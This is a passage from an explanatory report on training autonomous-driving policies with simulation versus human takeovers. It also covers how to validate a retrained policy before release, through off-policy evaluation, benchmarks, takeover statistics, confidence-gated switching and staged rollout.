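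DriveRL didn't need anyone to supervise a car, yet it beat the human recording in all six tests. It also beat the offline method, which learned from the same dataset but couldn't practise, by a large margin of up to 16 points.

### How far the benchmarks settle the question

The comparison with human drivers is weaker evidence for DriveRL than it looks. In reactive traffic, DriveRL scores 14 to 20 points higher than the human recording, but unlike a person, a recording can't respond when other cars behave differently than they did in the original drive. The comparison is fairer with replayed traffic, where the lead is 0.5 to 4 points. DriveRL also has an advantage in reactive traffic because those cars follow the same kind of rule as half of its training traffic. OpenGigaflow didn't have that advantage, and the rule-based planner outscored it in both tests.

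On NAVSIM, the camera-based student reached 95.3 with extra simulated training data, just above the human's 94.8. But the human had perfect scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, while the student scored 99.2, 99.4 and 97.3. The student scored higher overall because it made more progress (92.5 against 87.5). *DriveZero* illustrates this with scenes where the human hesitates although the road ahead is clear. Some of those drivers may have been needlessly slow, and others may have seen something the recorded data don't show.

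The part of the student that chooses between its candidate paths also learns to predict the components of the NAVSIM score, which helps on that benchmark in particular. *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), from KE:SAI, a research lab that also worked on OpenGigaflow, explains that NAVSIM simulates a planned path for a few seconds without replanning. On HUGSIM, where the student's actions affect the rendered scenes it sees next, the student completed 54.5 per cent of the average route. This was the best result among the methods compared, and the student had not trained on HUGSIM scenes, but it is far from human driving.

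Neither DriveRL's reward nor the nuPlan score penalises running a red light. In a separate set of training runs, Xiaomi's engineers added a traffic-light term to the reward. In scenes where the human had obeyed the light, the rate of red-light violations fell from 3.9 to 2.0 per cent. All six benchmark scores also fell, by 1.2 to 3.1 points, so a developer who looked only at the benchmark would have removed the term.

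### What a takeover adds

The best argument for keeping human corrections is that a driver can object to something nobody thought to include in the reward, such as frightening a cyclist or blocking an ambulance. A safety driver would take over at the first red light the car tried to run, even if the reward left out red lights. The takeover shows where to look for what was missing, though somebody still has to work out what it was.

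Takeovers also come from the system actually on the road, with its own cameras, calibration and software faults. DriveRL's training worlds contain exact positions, so the car can't fail to detect a lorry there unless somebody adds detection errors. Xiaomi's engineers added such errors for their road vehicles by mixing in recorded output from the cars' own perception systems. KE:SAI also wants real-vehicle tests to understand sensor noise and calibration.

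Neither argument requires the policy to copy the driver's action. A company could use a takeover only as a report of a fault, then fix the reward or the perception system and let the car practise. It could also get such reports from other sources, such as passengers or an automatic check of every drive.

### Letting the logs choose the scenes

A third approach, between pure simulation and learning directly from corrections, uses recordings to determine what the car practises. DRARL and TakeVLA use recordings of takeovers, while two larger projects use ordinary driving logs.

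In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) selected 4,305 risky clips of dense traffic from 2,000 hours of human driving. They rebuilt each one by *3D Gaussian splatting*, which represents a scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs that a program can render from new viewpoints. A policy already trained by imitation then practised in 3,968 of these scenes. It received a penalty for hitting a moving or stationary object, straying too far from the human's path, or turning too far from the path's direction. Any of these ended the attempt.

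The policy collided in 22.9 per cent of the remaining 337 scenes when this last stage used only imitation, and in 14.3 per cent when it used only reinforcement learning. With four steps of reinforcement learning for every step of imitation, the rate was 8.9 per cent. Imitating human drivers therefore helped prevent collisions even when the car could practise. But the other traffic only replayed its recorded motion, so the test didn't measure how well the policy deals with people who respond to it.

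*World Engine* (2026) selects its scenes by looking for failures:

1. Train a policy by imitation on recorded drives.
2. Run its plan in every recorded scene, and keep the scenes in which it would hit something or leave the road.
3. Rebuild these scenes by Gaussian splatting.
4. Use a learned model of traffic to generate variations, such as a car that cuts in more sharply.
5. Train the policy in them by reinforcement learning, with rewards for safety, comfort and progress and a penalty for moving too far from the original policy. Mix in ordinary recorded driving to prevent forgetting.

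This procedure can find the lorry failure without a takeover. If any human driver in the fleet has stopped for a stationary lorry, the scan can test whether the policy would have stopped too. The scan found 5,340 difficult scenes among about 50,000 on nuPlan. The table shows results on 288 other difficult scenes, each lasting four seconds.

| Further training | Scenes passed | Progress | Overall score |
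|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Imitating the difficult recordings | 74.5% | 47.6 | 61.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on synthetic replays | 87.2% | 32.5 | 63.2 |
| Practice without the traffic model | 78.0% | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| Full method | 88.9% | 47.7 | 70.1 |

Imitating the difficult recordings gained about two scenes, and the full method gained about 44. This is good evidence that a policy learns more from practice than from copying when both start from the same recordings. The comparison doesn't test corrections, though, because a takeover begins from the policy's own mistake and the imitated drives don't. The policy in the third row avoided more failures but made much less progress, which is a familiar problem.

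The team then applied the method to Huawei's production driving system, which had learned from 80,000 hours of driving. In simulated tests, collisions with vehicles cutting in fell by 45.5 per cent and collisions with moving objects in ordinary scenes fell by 13.2 per cent. On the road in Shanghai, the retrained system drove about 200 kilometres without a disengagement, while the original needed one safety-critical intervention. This difference is very weak evidence that retraining helped on the road, because a system that needs one intervention every 200 kilometres on average has a 37 per cent chance of needing none over that distance.

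*World Engine* describes only one round of this training, because further rounds tended to make the small research model unstable. Larger models may be more stable over repeated rounds, but nobody has shown this yet for the method.

Suppose the lorry log, with its takeover, went into each of these systems. They would use very different parts of it.

| System | What it would keep | What it would throw away |
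|---|---|---|
| DriveRL | The scene, the traffic and where the driver went next | The driver's actions, and the fact that anyone took over |
| OpenGigaflow | Nothing | Everything |
| RAD | The scene, and the recorded path as a limit on straying | The moment of the takeover and any stated reason |
| World Engine | The scene, if the policy still fails there, and possibly the drive as an example to imitate | The moment of the takeover and any stated reason |

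Discarding the driver's actions is sometimes an advantage. DriveRL could learn to change lane well before the lorry, instead of stopping behind it as the driver did. RAD measures the distance to the nearest point on the recorded path, so it would not penalise braking earlier, but it might treat an early lane change as straying from the path. None of the four methods would use the timing of the takeover as evidence that a person had lost confidence in the car.

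### What companies say they do

Developers mostly describe using a mixture of real driving and simulation. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo says that simulation reveals rare events before its cars meet them on the road. Waymo also describes an AI "Critic" that looks for bad driving in both real and simulated miles, from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking, and leaves engineers free to study the hardest cases. A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to take over, so a company that runs one needs a substitute for takeovers, such as this one.

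Baidu's *Apollo World* (2026) calls driving logs an essential foundation but notes that each one records only one outcome, so Baidu's simulator adds traffic that responds to the car. *Pony.ai at WAIC 2026* describes how the robotaxi company turns one recorded interaction at a junction into hundreds or thousands of training scenarios. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving lorries, combines real-world driving expertise with self-play and adds a separate safety layer that checks every planned path. Xiaomi's engineers report that DriveRL has driven a small fleet in real traffic, but they describe this as a demonstration and give no measured failure rate.

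These are companies' descriptions of their own products, and they list components without showing how much each one contributes. They do suggest that developers who rely heavily on simulation still want data from the road.

### What the disagreement is about

Whether takeovers are needed depends largely on how realistic the simulator is in the situations that matter. In DriveRL's simulated worlds, a vehicle that appears later in the recording is added only if the simulated car is within 5 metres of where the human was at that moment. A car that has fallen further behind meets no new traffic until it catches up. Gaussian splatting has a similar limit, since its images get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path, as it must in an early evasive manoeuvre.

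Learned simulators also struggle to represent hazardous behaviour when they are trained only on expert driving, as Yang, Chitta and colleagues found in *ReSim*. Takeover logs contain real examples of a car driving badly, so they might help train the simulator even if the policy never copies a correction.

The need for takeovers also depends on whether developers can write down what good driving is. In DriveRL's reward, a collision subtracts 1 and reaching the goal adds 0.5. Suppose that near the end of a drive, the car can reach its goal only through a gap where it has a probability p of a collision. The expected reward is 0.5(1 − p) − p, which is positive for any p below one third, so the car would be rewarded on average for taking risks that no passenger would accept. Such choices may hardly ever arise in training, and developers could easily set a larger penalty, but they would have to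 notice the problem first. A learned reward has its own weaknesses. Ren and colleagues found that fine-tuning directly on one worked less well than copying selected paths.

The hardest disagreement to resolve is over failures that nobody has seen. *World Engine* acknowledges that its scan can find only the kinds of failure already present in the logs. Self-play can produce new conflicts between cars without any recording, but it can't produce an object or a custom that the simulator doesn't contain. DriveRL's engineers added vehicles that brake suddenly to its training because they knew that these were rare in the data. Practice in simulation already looks better than takeovers for correcting a mistake like braking too gently for a lorry that the car has detected, since any simulator can reproduce it. But the first useful record of a hazard that nobody has thought to simulate may well be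 a takeover, provided that the driver noticed the hazard in time.

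## How can a retrained driving policy be shown to be better before release?

A policy retrained on takeovers may brake properly for the lorry but drive worse than its predecessor in other situations, so a car maker needs evidence about both before release. Tests that use only existing logs are the cheapest, simulation costs more, and driving on public roads is the most expensive and the most dangerous.

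### Estimating the return from old logs

*Off-policy evaluation* uses drives recorded under an old policy to estimate the return of a new one. The basic method weights each recorded drive by how much more likely the new policy would have been to produce it:

Ĵ(π_new) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ, where wᵢ = Πₜ π_new(aₜ|sₜ) / π_old(aₜ|sₜ)

Here n is the number of drives, Rᵢ is the return of drive i, and the product runs over the time steps of that drive. The method needs no model of traffic because the behaviour of other road users affects both probabilities equally and cancels out. The estimate is correct on average if the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take.

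The product makes the estimate very unstable. If the ratio is 1.2 at each of 50 steps (five seconds of driving), the weight is 1.2⁵⁰ ≈ 9,100, and that one drive can outweigh thousands of others. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the new policy chooses them 60 and 40 per cent of the time. A thousand 50-step drives then carry about as much information as 140 drives by the new policy. At 600 steps, matching one drive by the new policy takes about 17 billion recorded drives.

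Several refinements reduce the variance. One weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step, and another combines the weighted data with a critic's estimates. The variance often remains too large for the result to be useful, and the critic's estimates contain errors of their own.

Driving logs create two further difficulties. Many driving policies always choose their top-rated path, so the weight drops to zero as soon as the new policy chooses a different one. During a takeover, a human driver chooses the actions, and nobody knows how probable each action was.

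Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, use such an estimate to decide whether to accept an update. They keep some recorded drives for testing, weight the returns as above, and resample them many times to find a lower confidence bound on the new policy's return. The new policy replaces the current one only if this bound is at least as high as the current policy's estimated return. Their planner's return was 45 per cent higher than that of a planner trained with standard PPO in emergency cut-ins, and 64 per cent higher in ordinary cruising. But their planner falls back on a rule-based policy whenever that policy looks better, which may explain part of the gain.

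Resampling can only reuse drives in the log, so the bound won't reflect a kind of crash that the new policy would cause but no logged drive contains. Testing many candidates also weakens the rule. If a company tests 20 candidates with a 95 per cent bound and none is better than the current policy, it should expect about one to pass by luck.

### Comparing plans with recorded drives

An *open-loop* test runs the policy on recorded situations and compares its plans with what the car or driver did next. The test is fast and repeatable, but it can give a wrong plan a high score.

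In the lorry example, the four seconds of recorded path that begin two seconds before the takeover show weak braking, then the driver's hard braking. A plan that continues the weak braking hits the lorry but differs from the recorded path by only 0.8 metres on average. A plan that brakes at 3.2 m/s² from the start stops in time but differs by 1.0 metres, so average error ranks it below the plan that crashes. The error at the end of the four seconds ranks the plans correctly, at 5 metres for the weak braking and 0.6 for the plan that stops, although it too would penalise an early lane change.

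A model can also have low error on recorded driving because it has learned to continue at about its current speed, as cars mostly do. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) explains that such a model brakes too late when the car ahead slows down.

*Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) cites an early warning by Codevilla and colleagues that offline scores may not explain how well a model drives. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that open-loop tests can't measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery from mistakes. Those are the main things that training on takeovers should improve.

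Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published open-loop scores with closed-loop scores on Bench2Drive. Across seven driving models, distance from the recorded path barely predicted the driving score. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, but recalculating it from their figures gives −0.14. A perfect predictor would give −1.

The NAVSIM score, which combines collisions, progress and other measures, did far better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the Bench2Drive score across eight models. However, those models range from 46 to 89 points on Bench2Drive, and a retrained policy may differ from its predecessor by only a few points. In all 16 pairs of models more than 3 NAVSIM points apart, the model with the higher NAVSIM score also did better on Bench2Drive, but the order was reversed in three of the other 12 pairs. NAVSIM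 can therefore screen out poor candidates, but it is much less reliable for deciding whether a small gain is real.

Two of the three reversals involve SafeDrive, which has the best collision score of the eight models but only moderate progress. Wang and colleagues attribute these two reversals to Bench2Drive's penalties for slow driving. That explanation is doubtful, because they also say that slow driving is reported separately under the scoring rules used for these figures.

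More encouragingly, Waymo found that within one family of models, open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together as the data and computing power grew. A car maker that keeps the same model design might see the same relationship. But retraining on takeovers changes the kind of data as well as the amount, so the company would have to check whether the relationship still holds.

### Driving in simulation

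Closed-loop tests can expose errors that build up over time, but the result depends on how the simulator treats the rest of the world.

If the new policy waits at a junction where the old one pulled out, a replayed car behind may drive into it. Reactive traffic avoids this, but it is often more predictable than human drivers. The choice of traffic can change which policy looks better. On nuPlan's Val14 test, OpenGigaflow scored lower than the offline method of Selim and colleagues in replayed traffic and higher in reactive traffic.

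Reconstructed sensor views also test whether the car detects the lorry. But the images are poorer away from the recorded path, so a new policy that changes lane early may score worse in this test than one that stops late.

Scores also depend on the controller that turns a path into steering and braking, the simulator's physics and random events during the test, according to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). The scoring rules matter as well. The model Hydra-NeXt scored 65.9 on Bench2Drive's routes under one set of rules and 73.9 under another, a larger difference than many reported improvements.

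The survey recommends using at least one test based on real logs and one with reactive traffic. KE:SAI went further and tested a single camera-based policy on six benchmarks without changing its weights. The policy performed about as well as the best comparable published policy on each. Keeping the weights fixed across benchmarks guards against a policy that has only adapted to one of them. A car maker could do the same across its own simulators.

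These comparisons are between artificial tests, so they don't show how well simulated scores predict driving on the road. *World Engine* reported both simulated and road results, but its road test was too short to show how well one predicts the other. A car maker can check its simulator against its past releases, since it knows how each performed on the road. If the simulator ranks six past releases in the right order, luck is an unlikely explanation, because there are 720 possible orders.

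### Counting takeovers on the road

The most obvious road measure is the number of takeovers per 1,000 kilometres. If the old and new policies have rates λ₁ and λ₂ per kilometre, each must cover a distance of about

d = (1.96 + 0.84)² (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ − λ₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the rate falls by 20 per cent from one takeover per 1,000 kilometres, d is about 350,000 kilometres. The table shows how the distance grows when takeovers are rarer or the improvement is smaller.

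| Takeover rate under the old policy | Distance to detect a 50% fall | 20% fall | 10% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 km | 47,000 km | 350,000 km | 1.5 million km |
| 1 per 10,000 km | 470,000 km | 3.5 million km | 15 million km |
| 1 per 100,000 km | 4.7 million km | 35 million km | 150 million km |

Twenty test cars, each driving 200 kilometres a day, would need about three months under each policy to reach 350,000 kilometres. A fleet of 10,000 customers' cars, each driving 50 automated kilometres a day, would cover that distance in less than a day. In practice, the fleet would need longer because the formula treats takeovers as independent events, and a few nervous drivers may account for many of them.

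Even with enough distance, the takeover rate can change for reasons unrelated to the policy. Suppose drivers take over 4 times per 1,000 kilometres in cities and 0.5 times on motorways. If the share of city driving drops from a half to a quarter, the overall rate falls 39 per cent, from 2.25 to 1.38, although the car drives exactly as before. Drivers also take over less as they come to trust the system, whether or not the trust is justified, and they miss some errors.

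A fairer comparison would give the update to a randomly chosen half of the cars and track both halves over the same weeks. That removes most differences in roads, weather and drivers, but not the effect of people's reactions to the update itself. If a car brakes differently, its driver may take over more often until they get used to it.

California has stopped relying on this measure. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) used to require companies testing automated cars to report every disengagement, including precautionary and routine ones. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which accompanies its 2026 rules, concludes that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The reports also left out much of the driving, because the requirement didn't apply to cars operating under deployment permits, according to the DMV's *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California*.

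Under the new rules, companies report a test driver's takeover only if it follows a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from driving reliably. This excludes takeovers for comfort or a change of route. It may also exclude the lorry takeover, because a car can brake too gently even when every component works as designed. A car maker therefore can't use the official count to measure planning errors.

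Companies must also report collisions, distance driven and vehicles that get stuck, according to Inside Global Tech, a legal blog. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue notices for suspected traffic violations, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond. Some of these duties overlap with existing reporting to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. The reports and notices cover some failures that no driver was present to prevent, but they describe cars already on the road, so they help little in choosing between two candidate policies.

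### Using the new policy only where it looks better

A car maker that is still unsure whether the new policy is better can keep the old one in the car and let the new one act only in some situations. *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) pairs a learned policy with a rule-based one in this way. The learned policy acts only if the rule-based one seems to be performing poorly and confidence in the learned policy is high.

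Cao, Jiang and colleagues developed the idea into a method called DCARL in *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* (2023). They call its improvement "guaranteed", meaning that more training improves performance or leaves it unchanged. They report that DCARL matched or outperformed the car's default policy at every stage, in simulation and on an experimental vehicle, which they demonstrated at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics.

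Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, describe a closely related switch:

1. Draw several random samples from the training data, each as large as the original, allowing repeats.
2. Train a separate critic on each sample, starting from different random weights.
3. In each state, let every critic compare the learned policy's action with the baseline policy's.
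4. Use the learned action only if the critics rate it higher on average, a large enough share of them agree, and the training data contain enough similar cases.

In tests on unprotected left turns, the combined system did better than the baseline even when the learned policy was poorly trained, and it improved with more data.

Using the switch isn't always safer, however. Suppose the old policy is the baseline in the lorry example, and seven of ten critics give the new policy's firmer braking a higher value. If the rule requires eight, the car keeps using the old policy and brakes too gently.

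A guarantee of this kind assumes that the spread between the critics reflects how wrong they could be. But critics trained on the same log can share an error. The recorded drive with weak braking ended safely because the driver stepped in, so all ten might give weak braking a high value. The guarantee also covers only what the reward measures, and it depends on the baseline. Hu and colleagues object that a fixed baseline doesn't ensure each update is better than the last. If the baseline scores 60 and the first update scores 80, a second update that scores 65 still beats the baseline. Using the latest release as the baseline would address that objection, but the critics could still share errors.

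Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*, apply a similar switch to training. A person first supervises a simulated car using a version of PVP, which teaches a human-guided policy π_g. A second policy then starts as a copy of π_g and practises for a reward. It controls the car only where a critic gives it a probability above 1 − δ of doing better than π_g. For the combined policy π_b, Li and colleagues state the bound

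J(π_b) ≥ J(π_g) − (1 − β) √2 σ_max Φ⁻¹(δ) / (1 − γ)

where σ_max is an upper limit on the critic's uncertainty and β is the share of control that stays with π_g, weighted by how much the two policies differ. The bound can't be right for a cautious switch. If the switch requires 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and Φ⁻¹(δ) is −1.64, so the subtracted term becomes a gain. That gain grows with σ_max, so a less certain critic would guarantee a larger improvement. The derivation also treats the critic's estimates as if they were the true values.

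The experimental results are better than the theory. In MetaDrive, the success rate rose from 83 per cent after the supervised phase to 91 per cent after the second phase, and collisions per drive roughly halved. The second phase took 950,000 steps and caused about 140 collisions, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a road. Neither this study nor the one by Hu and colleagues compares its method with DCARL, so neither tests DCARL's guarantee.

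### Regression tests and staged release

A *regression test* reruns situations that an earlier version has faced, to check that an update fixes old failures without causing new ones. Past takeovers are an obvious source of test cases, and Ren and colleagues tested their update on nearly 600. Each scene needs variations, such as a different speed, a wet road or a lorry parked half on the verge, because otherwise the policy might pass by repeating one manoeuvre. The set also needs uneventful drives, to check whether the car now brakes unnecessarily.

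The average score isn't enough to decide on a release. Suppose an update fixes 40 of 600 scenes and breaks 20 others. Chance alone would produce a net gain that large only about once in 100 times. But if the car hits a pedestrian in three of the 20 newly failed scenes, the car maker should fix those failures before releasing the update.

Regression tests lose most of their value if the policy has trained on the same cases or nearly identical ones. If a program splits the 600 frames of the lorry log at random between training and testing, nearly every test frame will have an almost identical neighbour in the training data. Two cars that pass the same lorry ten minutes apart also produce nearly the same scene. It is therefore safer to hold out whole takeovers, along with any others from the same place and day.

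A test set becomes less reliable when it is used repeatedly to choose between policies, even if no policy is trained on it. Suppose 20 candidate policies all have a true success rate of 80 per cent, and each is tested on 600 scenes. If their results vary independently, the best will score about 83 per cent by luck. One remedy is to choose a candidate using one set of scenes and then test it once on another.

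After these tests, developers still have to show that the policy works on real roads, a few cars at a time. California requires a similar progression for driverless cars. Companies must test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply for deployment, according to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026). Light vehicles must cover 50,000 miles (80,000 kilometres) in each test phase. That may be enough to expose frequent faults, but it is too short to detect small improvements. If the old policy needs one takeover per 1,000 kilometres, driving 80,000 kilometres under each policy would reliably detect a fall in the takeover rate only if it were about 40 per cent or more.

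Releasing the update to a small part of the fleet first limits the damage from serious failures, but gives only weak evidence that they are rare. Suppose the update goes to 100 of the fleet's 10,000 cars, and those 100 cars together drive 5,000 kilometres a day. After 30 days without a serious failure, the car maker can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one per 50,000 kilometres. At that rate, the full fleet could still have ten serious failures a day. The release should therefore expand in steps, and the cars should return to the previous version if failures exceed the limit set for that step.

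The first stage also produces takeovers that the new policy can't have trained on. The company can keep some of them out of the next round of retraining and use them to test the next update.
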